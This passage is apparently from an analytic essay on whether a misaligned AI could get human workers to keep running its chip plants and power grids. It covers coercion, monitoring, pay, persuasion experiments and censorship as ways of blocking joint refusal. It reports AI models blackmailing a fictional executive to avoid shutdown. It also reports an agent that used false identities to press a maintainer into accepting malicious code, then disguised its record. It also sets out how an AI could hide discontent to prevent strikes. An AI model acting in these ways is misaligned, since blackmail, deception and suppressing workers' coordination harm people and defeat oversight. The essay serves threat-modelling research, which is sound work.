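A reader of Blattman's post objected that a good fighter's skills may be worth little elsewhere. Similarly, chip engineers' most valuable skills are useful mainly to chip firms, so an AI that controlled all of those firms would close off the engineers' best alternatives.

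### Educated captives at computers

Criminals in Southeast Asia coerce people who once had good alternatives. They advertise office jobs abroad, then confiscate the applicants' passports and force them to run online scams. Guards and walls keep the victims from going home to whatever jobs they could have had. UN News' *Forced online scams* (2026) reports that recruiters look for people who speak English well and often have degrees. ICAT's *Forced into Crime* (2026), a statement by a group of international agencies, adds that many victims speak several languages and have digital skills.

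The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) estimated in February 2026 that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries worked in scam operations. OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem* (2026) explains that most of them had been deceived about the work or the conditions. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, still gave the same figure in September. Counts of the victims vary more. In July, DW reported that the head of the UN's migration agency had put the number caught up in the industry at 300,000, while DVB (2026) reported that the agency put the number of people trafficked in the tens of thousands. These figures may differ partly because the larger one includes everyone who works in the compounds, even managers, while the smaller one includes only those whom traffickers brought there.

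The captives generate large profits, which an estimate cited by OHCHR puts at $64 billion a year worldwide. Divided among an estimated 300,000 people, that would be about $213,000 each, although the two estimates come from different sources and may not cover the same operations. UN News reports 2025 scam losses of between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand.

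OHCHR interviewed 19 survivors and drew on the accounts of dozens more. Some had worked 16 to 19 hours a day, for a month or longer without a day off. Managers tortured members of low-performing teams in front of the others at morning assemblies, and penalized people for yawning. One man had to sign an 18-month contract to make $200,000 for the company, and a Thai captive had a target of $9,500 a day. Even here, managers used pay as well as force. Most interviewees received some wages, though none received everything the recruiters had promised.

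Scam compounds show that captives can do work that takes education and some ingenuity. But force may suit scamming for the same reason it suited cotton. Managers can count the money every day, and a captive who bungles a conversation loses one target but doesn't break a machine. Managers can also hand out scripts, which scam operations increasingly use AI to write.

A captive who handles information can do more damage by leaking it. Neo Lu, whose captors made him work as an accountant, sent The New York Times hundreds of pages of financial records while still inside the scam camp, as FlowingData's *Tracking operations in an online scam labor camp* recounts. Another worker, known as Red Bull, recorded his compound's chats for WIRED, which turned the recordings into 4,000 pages of logs, according to Online Journalism Awards' *He Leaked the Secrets of a Southeast Asian Scam Compound*. Survivors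 describe constant surveillance at their desks and in their rooms, but the surveillance evidently had gaps. An AI that read everything on every screen might have stopped both leaks.

### Watching for carelessness

A small calculation, which comes from none of these works, shows why monitoring matters so much. Suppose that taking care costs a technician 1 unit of trouble per shift. If she is careless, the AI notices with probability m. If she is careful, it wrongly blames her with probability f. A penalty P makes care worthwhile for her if

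(m − f)P ≥ 1,

and a bonus for every shift without blame has to be just as large. The table compares poor monitoring, where m is 0.3 and f is 0.2, with close monitoring, where m is 0.9 and f is 0.05.

| | Poor monitoring | Close monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty or bonus needed | 10 | 1.2 |
| Average penalty a careful worker suffers | 2 | 0.06 |
| Average bonus a careful worker receives | 8 | 1.1 |

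Threats work badly when monitoring is poor. The penalty has to be brutal, and careful workers often suffer it by mistake, so they will try to escape or stop making an effort. Bonuses avoid this problem, and they leave the technician 7 units better off, after subtracting the effort of taking care. When monitoring is close, a mild threat is enough, and workers who do the job properly are seldom punished. An AI that still preferred to pay could pay the technician much less, leaving her only about 0.1 units better off.

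Something like this has happened to free workers. Truck drivers who own their trucks have a reason to drive gently, because they pay for the wear. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), George Baker and Thomas Hubbard found that American trucking firms relied less on drivers who owned their trucks after on-board computers let the firms check how drivers drove. Monitoring partly replaced the incentive that came from ownership. Unlike forced workers, though, these drivers could still quit. Beber and Blattman conclude in *The Industrial Organization of Rebellion* that rebel leaders are more likely to force children to join when supervising and punishing them takes few resources.

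An AI could go further than a trucking firm by watching workers through cameras and telling them through earpieces what to do at each step. German arms plants made complicated products with people who knew only a few movements, but they needed machines and foremen for each job. An AI could supervise every worker individually and change the instructions at any time. A technician replacing a pump would not have to decide which valve to close first, because the AI could tell her and watch her close it.

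Close monitoring would let an AI force people to do a lot of careful work, but three problems would remain. Some mistakes, such as letting in a trace of contamination, don't show for months, and by then nobody can tell who made them. Workers also notice things the AI doesn't know to ask about, such as an odd smell near a transformer, but they have good reason to keep quiet if they expect punishment for every fault. And if Fenoaltea is right that fear itself makes people clumsy, monitoring would do little to fix that. It might let the AI use milder threats, but being watched all day is also stressful.

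The AI can only judge work that it understands. As long as engineers know things about a lithography machine that the AI doesn't, it can't tell a sensible improvisation from a mistake, so it has to rely on their goodwill. As it learns the trade, it can check more of their work and instruct less experienced people to do the rest. Skilled workers could therefore lose their protection against coercion years before the AI became self-sufficient.

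### Paying the specialists

An AI would need to keep rewarding people longest in jobs where the right action isn't known in advance and a mistake does serious damage. These include finding out why a chip plant's yields have dropped, repairing a machine there that has failed in a new way, and restoring power after a large blackout, when grid operators may have to decide quickly with unreliable information. The AI would have the least need to reward people for hauling, digging, laying cable, cleaning and assembling parts to instructions, and those jobs are likely to employ far more people. Even specialists might work for modest rewards, as Tupolev's engineers did for decent food and a chance of release.

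Rewards for the pick-men at Potosí did not protect the carriers, whose villages had to send men under a labor draft called the mita. From 1573 to 1812, the mita took about one in seven adult men from each affected district in Peru and Bolivia to mine silver at Potosí or mercury at Huancavelica.

The draft probably did harm that outlasted it by two centuries. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) compared places just inside and just outside the boundary of the drafted area. According to MIT News, communities on both sides grew the same crops and had the same ethnic composition. Dell found that households in the drafted districts consume about 25% less today, and that stunted growth is about 6 percentage points more common among their children. These districts historically had fewer large landowners and less schooling. They are still less connected to roads, and more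 of their people are subsistence farmers. Closer monitoring might have made the carriers deliver more ore, but it would not have helped their villages.

Many people in the spared districts worked for large landowners, so prosperity was not shared equally there either. Dell's figures therefore measure the harm of the draft against another unequal system, and the gap might have been larger in a comparison with a fair one.

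A specialist could ask the AI to look after other people as part of her pay. It might agree to care for her father, since that would take few resources and give her a reason to stay. It might also treat him as a hostage, and his care could look much the same. Either way, the AI would look after only people whom specialists knew and cared about. To protect the carriers, the pick-men would have had to refuse to work unless the carriers were paid too.

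## What AI systems have got people to do so far

AI systems now influence people, and researchers have measured how well they do it in experiments with tens of thousands of participants.

This evidence is easy to overrate. If an AI writes a blackmail note in a test, that shows it will try blackmail, but not that anyone would give in. If a chatbot changes someone's opinion of a tax, it has persuaded them, but they haven't had to do anything. A misaligned AI would need much more from, say, a turbine operator, who would have to turn up for every shift for years and do the job well.

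### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known attempts come from tests by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put an AI agent in charge of email at a fictional company. The agent could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misread the setup. In a version adapted for them, they used blackmail in 9% and 1% of runs, respectively.

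Lynch and colleagues deliberately left the agent few other ways to save itself, so these figures don't show how often an AI would blackmail someone in ordinary use. But when Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in under 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested, so the models weren't simply playing along with an obvious fiction.

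Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) traced the blackmail mainly to the text that models learn from first, which includes many stories about AIs that will do anything to survive. The later training that turns a model into an assistant consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not correct this. Anthropic got better results from training examples that explained why an action was right than from examples that only showed good behavior. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has avoided blackmail completely in this test. But it is now famous, so newer models may be avoiding blackmail partly because they recognize the test.

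These are all rates of attempted blackmail. The executive was a fictional character in emails, so he could not give in or call the police, and the tests did not measure how a real executive would respond. The agent also wanted very little from him, only that he cancel a shutdown. Keeping an engineer at work would take months of threats, and criminals who blackmail real people mostly ask for money because it is simpler.

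AI may be better at learning the secret in the first place. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a 2025 talk by Gausen, described experiments by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. About 16,000 people played games in which they did better if they kept information from any partner who turned out to be an AI. The AI systems still got more secrets out of them than human players did. But these secrets mattered only in the game, and an engineer would presumably guard a real affair more carefully.

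### A maintainer who said no

In July 2026 an AI tried to manipulate a real person. AISI had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, and its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unapproved action against real people or organizations in 10 of the challenge's 122 runs.

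*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that AISI tested seven models and counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

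Researchers disagree about how much to infer from this. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, was more worried, because agents from more than one developer had chosen routes their operators had not authorized. Both have a point. The agent was working on a task people had given it, in a setting they had made permissive and partly misconfigured. But nobody had told it to lie, which Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, considers the most troubling part. A misaligned AI could deceive people in this way without disliking them, if deception helped it achieve a goal.

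The incident is weaker evidence of whether people would comply. One maintainer refused, but maintainers are unusually hard to fool because checking other people's code is a large part of their job. A technician who gets a work order from head office, by contrast, has no comparable duty to doubt it.

The same trick has worked for patient human attackers. From 2021, someone calling themselves Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a free program for compressing data, while other accounts complained that its maintainer was too slow. Over more than two years, Jia Tan did a good deal of useful work on the program and became a co-maintainer, then hid a back door in it in early 2024. An engineer at Microsoft discovered the back door by luck a few weeks later. An AI that wanted to win an engineer's trust this way might also have to be helpful for a long time first.

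AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of two years of its research, lists the July incident alongside cases in which people used AI to deceive others. In one example, groups linked to governments used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies. An AI posing as an employer would have to deceive workers rather than employers, but the scheme suggests that ordinary hiring checks can fail to establish the other party's identity.

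### Fourteen minutes of argument

Persuasion experiments provide much better evidence that AI's attempts to influence people can succeed. AISI has run dozens of studies of AI influence with over 80,000 participants, most of whom took part in studies of political opinion.

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes an AI persuasive by having 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Making models larger or tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less, so an AI that wanted to persuade an engineer might gain little from studying her private life. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their factual claims less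 accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including the winners of a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The debaters chose the issues, got paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had out-persuaded them and saw what it would have written in their place.

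| Persuader | Change in opinion compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual human who did better than the AI once they allowed for chance.

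The AI seems to have won simply because it wrote so much more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters. The more checkable claims a persuader made in a conversation, the more participants' opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. Participants mostly couldn't tell when claims were false, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up.

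Knowledge of an issue did not help people much in the experiment. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. An engineer would catch false claims about her own machine more easily than false claims about foreign policy. But she may know no more than anyone else about who will use the chips, and an AI would have the most reason to mislead her about that.

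Most of the change in opinion wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, a median of 10 months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Signatures, pennies and clicks

Agreeing with a policy requires no action, so researchers have also measured whether AI can get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, in which AI models urged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition.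 A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

These are large effects for such short conversations. But changing people's minds doesn't necessarily get them to act. The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures, and packing a conversation with information worked best for changing opinions but worst for getting signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters whom the AI prompted to act. This suggests that an AI looking for helpers would do best among engineers who already sympathized with it, much as spy agencies increasingly find recruits whose loyalties are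 already divided.

The first experiment also included a task a little like work, in which participants could click on the screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organization. People whom the AI had tried to persuade made 2.3 more clicks on average than the control group, and even this effect was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty, one of eight. The same people were quite willing to sign, so effort seems to have been harder to get from them than signatures.

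AI has more easily persuaded people to give money, at least in small amounts. In the last study of their series, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation no longer detectably affected how much they gave.

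The experiment paid people about £12 an hour, or 20 pence a minute, so in about ten minutes the AI persuaded the average person to give up roughly one minute's pay. It might have got more if people had been allowed to donate over £1. But this is far less than persuading someone to work underpaid for a year, and the donors believed they were helping children.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger sum and found no clear effect on giving. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. Yet on average they said they would give £25.80 after talking to the chatbot,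 £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and these differences were small enough to be chance.

This is good evidence that people can admire an AI's advice without acting on it. It is only weak evidence that AI can't get people to donate larger sums, because nobody had told this one to push for donations. When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversation, when it named an amount, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisors. It had adjusted to the person it was talking to. An AI with a purpose of its own might adjust much less, or might agree with people mainly to win them over. Participants who felt that their advisor agreed with them also found it less manipulative.

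There is also some evidence that AI can encourage people to break rules. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Leib and colleagues in which advice in favor of dishonesty made people less honest, whether a human or an AI had written it. But cheating in an experiment carries little danger. No one in these studies had to risk a job, an injury or a prison sentence, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a study that required it.

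### Advice that people asked for

People take more serious steps when they have asked for advice. In another AISI study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice.

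This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because 59.5% of the control group also reported following advice from their chat. The study had no group that received the same advice from a friend, or no advice, so it can't show how many people would have done the same thing anyway. Participants had also brought their own problems to a chatbot that was meant to help, and Luettgau and colleagues relied on self-reports of what participants did afterward.

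Still, people reported following more than 60% of the advice that Luettgau and colleagues classed as high-stakes, meaning that it was time-consuming, hard to reverse or otherwise consequential. About 65% of those who had discussed their careers followed the advice. An AI that wanted more engineers at a power plant could suggest the job to people who were already asking what to do with their lives, rather than argue with people who disliked the idea, and the suggestion might even be sensible. But people recruited this way would leave if the job turned out to be bad.

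Giving GPT-4o personal details about participants slightly raised the share who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. This fits the finding that tailoring political arguments adds little to their effect. At the follow-up, well-being was no higher among participants who had received personal advice than among those who had chatted about their hobbies.

### Attached to a chatbot

An AI that people have grown fond of might influence them for longer than one that has only won an argument with them. Hannah Kirk of AISI led the main trial of this, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it seek a closer or more distant relationship with the user, then had people talk to it in 20 daily sessions. According to Gausen, about 3,500 people took part over a month. They became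 most attached to versions that sought a relationship only moderately. Over the weeks, they enjoyed the conversations less but wanted them more, and some showed distress at the prospect of separation. The conversations lifted their mood briefly but brought no lasting benefit.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can keep people coming back without giving them much. Salib and Goldstein's hired workers stay because the exchange is good for them, but these participants kept wanting conversations that they enjoyed less and less. However, they only had to talk, and nobody tested whether an attached user would do an AI a favor, let alone work for it.

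Some users who were attached to an AI model have campaigned on their own initiative to keep it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Users organized again when OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and many compared losing it to losing a friend. OpenAI removed it anyway, noting that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

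There is no good evidence that GPT-4o tried to bring about these campaigns. People campaigned for it because they found it agreeable company. Most of what they did took little effort, such as posting messages, signing petitions and threatening to cancel subscriptions. But an AI that depends on people needs their consent to keep running as well as their work, and these supporters tried to stop OpenAI from switching a model off and succeeded once. A million users who would miss a misaligned AI might help it more by opposing its shutdown than they ever could by working for it. It would have to remain good company, though, and most of the people who loved it would not be the ones who maintain its chips.

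### People who let the AI decide

In ordinary use, a few people let an AI decide what they will do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used privacy-preserving software to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, hand over moral judgments to the AI, or hand over actions that ought to express their own values. Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs, about one in 2,100 for handing over moral judgments, and about one in 6,000 for handing over actions. They mostly measured what a conversation could lead to, because they usually couldn't see what users did next.

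Some of the severe cases look like obedience. Some users called the AI "Master" or "owner" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others had it write their romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying, then came back for the next instruction. These cases make Cotra's picture of people who wear earpieces and do what an AI tells them seem less far-fetched, although these users chose the arrangement and could close the chat window whenever they liked.

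Some users who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me." Others acted in the real world on conspiracy theories that the AI had confirmed. Luettgau and colleagues also mention much more serious cases, in which people allege that conversations with chatbots contributed to psychosis or suicide. If these allegations are right, AI can do grave harm to vulnerable people. But harming people is very different from getting skilled work out of them, because they must be well enough to do it.

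Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as moderately or severely disempowering. Companies that train their models to win approval may therefore be encouraging this behavior unintentionally. Such conversations also appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among those that users sent in as feedback, though the kind of people who sent feedback may have changed over that time.

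One conversation in 6,000 comes to about 250 in a sample of 1.5 million, and it adds up to a lot when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. But an AI that needed a chip plant could not choose its workers from everyone who uses chatbots. The study counted conversations rather than people, but if one person in 6,000 were ready to let an AI run their life in this way, a plant with 3,000 employees would more likely than not have no such person on its staff.

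### From a conversation to a year's work

AI's skill at persuasion has been hard to find outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI persuaded people better than experts do, political campaigns and intelligence agencies, which all have access to it, should be getting visible results, and finds no evidence that they are. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion, and says it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive AI is at any given moment. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

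Their doubts are reasonable, though people are least likely to notice and report manipulation when it succeeds. One likely reason for the gap is that researchers pay participants in experiments to read what the AI writes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that fifteen minutes of someone's attention is hard to get in normal life, and a voter can delete the message.

The main obstacle to political persuasion is getting people to pay attention, and an AI in a workplace would hardly face it. If it wrote a power plant operator's instructions, answered her technical questions and summarized the news from head office, she would spend hours a day reading its words as part of her job. Weak results from election campaigns may therefore be a poor guide to what an AI could do at work.

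Such an AI could also try to persuade the same person repeatedly. If the change in opinions that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded at a steady rate, it halved about every three and a half months. A weekly conversation could then easily maintain it if the fortieth worked as well as the first, but nobody has tested whether it would. The operator would also have months to compare what the AI told her with what she saw and to discuss it with her colleagues, which participants in the experiments had little chance to do.

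We also can't judge the quality of work from the experiments, because a signature or a penny counts the same whether the person giving it is enthusiastic or bored. Nobody has measured whether people whom an AI has talked into a difficult job do it carefully, or tell the AI about faults it hasn't asked about. The clearest cases of people doing steady work for an AI are still those where somebody pays them, like the staff of Luna's shop.

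The effect of AI's present powers of persuasion on a chip plant would depend mainly on how many staff would stay without them. Suppose the plant needs at least 90 of its 100 specialists, and an AI could persuade an extra 20 to stay, about the same effect as in the second petition experiment. If 75 would have stayed anyway, because the pay is normal and they see nothing wrong, the AI could raise the number to 95 and keep the plant open. If they all knew what the chips were for and only 5 were willing to stay, the AI could raise the number only to 25, and the plant would close.

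## Whether controlled information stops people refusing together

That plant closes because 75 of its 100 specialists walk out. But each decides for herself, and if only one walks out, the other 99 can keep the plant running. Her refusal barely affects the AI, while she loses her job or worse. The plant is at risk only if at least 11 people refuse at about the same time, so a misaligned AI could employ specialists who nearly all wanted to leave, as long as they never learned that the others wanted to leave too.

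In Thompson's most hopeful result, an AI pays people in advance because they produce nothing extra until it does. This also assumes that people can act together to withhold this extra output. If controlling information stops them from doing so, they lose their best protection, even though the AI needs their work as much as before.

### A strike that nearly everyone wants

Take a power plant with 100 technicians, of whom 80 would like to stop work. If at least 50 strike, the AI has to give way and each striker gains 2. If fewer strike, the AI singles them out and each loses 8. Anyone who stays at work gets 0. A technician who thinks the strike will succeed with probability p does better by joining if

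2p > 8(1 − p),

which means that p has to be above 0.8. Wanting the strike isn't enough, because she has to be fairly sure that many others will join.

Now suppose the AI runs the plant's messaging system and secretly blocks complaints, so that each of the 80 unhappy technicians thinks only about 30 people feel as she does. Each expects a strike to fail and goes to work.

Correcting the mistake in private might change nothing. Suppose someone slips an accurate survey under each technician's door. Each technician learns that 80 people want to stop, but she doesn't know that the others got the survey too. As far as she can tell, they still think only 30 are unhappy and will turn up as usual, so she turns up as well. But if someone reads the survey aloud in the canteen, everyone hears it and sees everyone else hearing it. The number is then common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone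 knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Chwe (1998) argues in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* that people need common knowledge to solve coordination problems like this one. He uses this to explain why mass ceremonies give rulers power, and why companies use popular, expensive television shows to advertise products that people want to share with others. Anyone watching such a show knows that many others are watching too.

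Experiments support the idea, at least for small stakes. Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes how Thomas and colleagues paired people online as a butcher and a baker who could work together for mutual benefit or play safe alone. According to Thomas, quoted on the blog New Savanna (2015), about 15% cooperated when they had only private knowledge of the opportunity, about 50% with shared knowledge, and 85% with common knowledge.

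*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) finds that people treat anything that happens in public view as common knowledge, instead of working through an endless chain of "she knows that I know." In one study, participants watched videos of two security guards who both saw a coffee spill. When the guards had seen it in plain view of each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that the guards could hold beliefs about each other's beliefs to an enormous depth, compared with 17.5% when each guard had seen it while hidden from the other. An AI that wanted to prevent strikes would therefore be more concerned with what technicians saw together than with what each of them knew.

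The AI would not always gain from keeping the technicians silent, though. If only 40 of the 100 wanted to stop, they would learn from an open count that they were too few, so the AI might let them hold one.

### Why people misjudge each other

Technicians who eat lunch together every day might not notice that most of them are unhappy, because each may hide it from the others. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification and explains that people who dislike their government often do it as long as the opposition looks weak.

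In his model, a person's public preference may differ from her private one. She chooses her public position based on two rewards. The social reward for taking a side grows with the number of people already on it, and the satisfaction of being honest shrinks as her public position moves away from what she really thinks. She ignores how her choice might change the country, because one person's effect is tiny. Each person therefore has a tipping point, which is how large the opposition must appear before she joins it. Those who dislike the government most switch earliest.

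Ten operators on a shift might differ in how many colleagues must complain openly before they will. One needs none, another needs one, a third needs two, and so on, so the first complaint sets off the second and soon all ten are complaining. But if the second operator needed two instead of one, only the first would complain, even though the crew's feelings about their employer would be almost the same. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models Revised*, describe how differences this small can stall a cascade, which makes it very hard to predict whether a group will act.

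An AI could exploit this without changing anyone's mind. It might only need to delay one message, or move the first operator to another site before the second one heard her.

Kuran's historical examples show how well discontent can stay hidden. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed, and in December his lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Three days before the Tsar fell in 1917, the British ambassador in Petrograd reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious." Kuran (1991) argues in *Now out of Never* that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communism before 1989 misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

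The theory is hard to test, since nobody can measure hidden preferences until the regime has fallen. But it fits these cases well, and it suggests that a regime can last for decades while people hide their discontent, then collapse within weeks. It also suggests that rulers are often as badly informed as everyone else, as the Shah was when he thought the demonstrators were a fanatical fringe. An AI that could read private messages might detect discontent much earlier, unless people knew it was reading them and lied in them too.

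### Rulers who seem competent

Kuran's citizens want change but don't dare to say so. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes rulers who instead stop people from wanting change, by convincing them that their rulers govern well. Its examples include Vladimir Putin in Russia, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore.

Their model has a ruler, a small informed elite and the general public. The elite can see whether the ruler is competent. The public sees only its own living standards, which are higher on average under a competent ruler but can fall under a competent or an incompetent one. If people conclude that the ruler is incompetent, they revolt. The elite can try to warn them, and the ruler can censor the warnings or buy the elite's silence, but both take money that would otherwise support living standards. The ruler can also put out propaganda that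 blames bad times on outside events.

A made-up example shows how this can fool people who reason perfectly well. Suppose they think a ruler is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that a bad year happens 20% of the time under a competent ruler and 60% of the time under an incompetent one. From a bad year alone, they should put the chance that the ruler is competent at 25%. Suppose they also think that the elite would always try to warn them about an incompetent ruler, and that such a ruler could block the warning only 30% of the time. If they hear no warning, they should raise that chance to about 53%. If people revolt only when they think the ruler is probably incompetent, an incompetent ruler who really blocks every warning would survive the bad year.

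If people knew that the ruler blocked everything, they would learn nothing from silence, and the figure would go back to 25%. Rulers of this kind therefore hide their censorship. Lee got friendly shareholders into media companies and sued journalists, and Peru's Alberto Fujimori bribed television stations.

They also have reason to avoid open violence, which would spoil their image. Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders who came to power in non-democracies after 1945 and lasted at least five years. Of those who took office in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% in the 2000s group. The share that held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% of those who took office in the 1970s to 16% of those who did in the 2000s. Reporting has improved over time, so the real declines may be larger.

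The end of the Cold War and the human rights movement probably contributed to the fall in killings, as Guriev and Treisman acknowledge, so the fall alone doesn't prove that deception replaced violence. Other evidence fits their account more specifically. In the speeches they examined, words about violence made up 1.41% of the text for openly violent dictators and 0.51% for rulers they class as informational autocrats. The informational autocrats talked about the economy and public services much as democratic leaders do. In polls from countries with heavy censorship, people with a university education were up to about 8 percentage points less likely than others to think the media were free. They also approved less of their rulers than others did, whereas in well-established democracies they approved more.

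This matters for an AI because the people it needs most, such as chip engineers, are mostly well educated, and Guriev and Treisman's evidence suggests that such people are the hardest to fool about how a country is run. Violence can also backfire when it is exposed. Ukraine's president Leonid Kuchma had used secret files to threaten farm directors. In 2000, a tape seemed to implicate him in a journalist's killing, and the demonstrations that followed eventually led to the Orange Revolution.

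### What Chinese censors removed

A government that censors mainly to protect its reputation would delete criticism, while one that fears joint action would delete anything that might bring people together, whether or not it is critical. To compare these two explanations for censorship in China, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before the censors could delete them, and later checked which had disappeared (*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*).

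They followed 85 topics for six months in 2011 and found 87 bursts of discussion, each of which they traced to an event. When the event was a protest or otherwise likely to lead to collective action, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than at other times. For government policies it was 1 point lower, and for other news 4 points lower. Censors were no more likely to remove harsh criticism of leaders than praise. People could discuss rising food prices, but censors removed posts about a rush to buy salt, which some people wrongly believed would protect them from radiation after the Fukushima accident. Censors also removed posts supporting an environmental organizer whom the central government supported.

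*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts this explanation with the view that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The censors may have had both motives. But if they often let criticism stand, they evidently thought it was safe for people to see that others were unhappy, as long as people didn't see others beginning to act. In the strike example, each technician's decision also depends on how many colleagues will walk out, and complaints are only a rough guide to that.

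The study is better evidence of what the censors feared than of whether they succeeded. King and colleagues cite an estimate that China had 180,000 "mass incidents," such as protests, in 2010. The censorship may have kept these incidents local, but it didn't stop people from protesting.

It also took a lot of human labor. Individual sites employed up to 1,000 censors. They read posts mostly by hand and took down most of the ones they objected to within a day. An AI could read every post before anyone else saw it, and it would not need to recruit thousands of people who might sympathize with the strikers.

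### Students who didn't look

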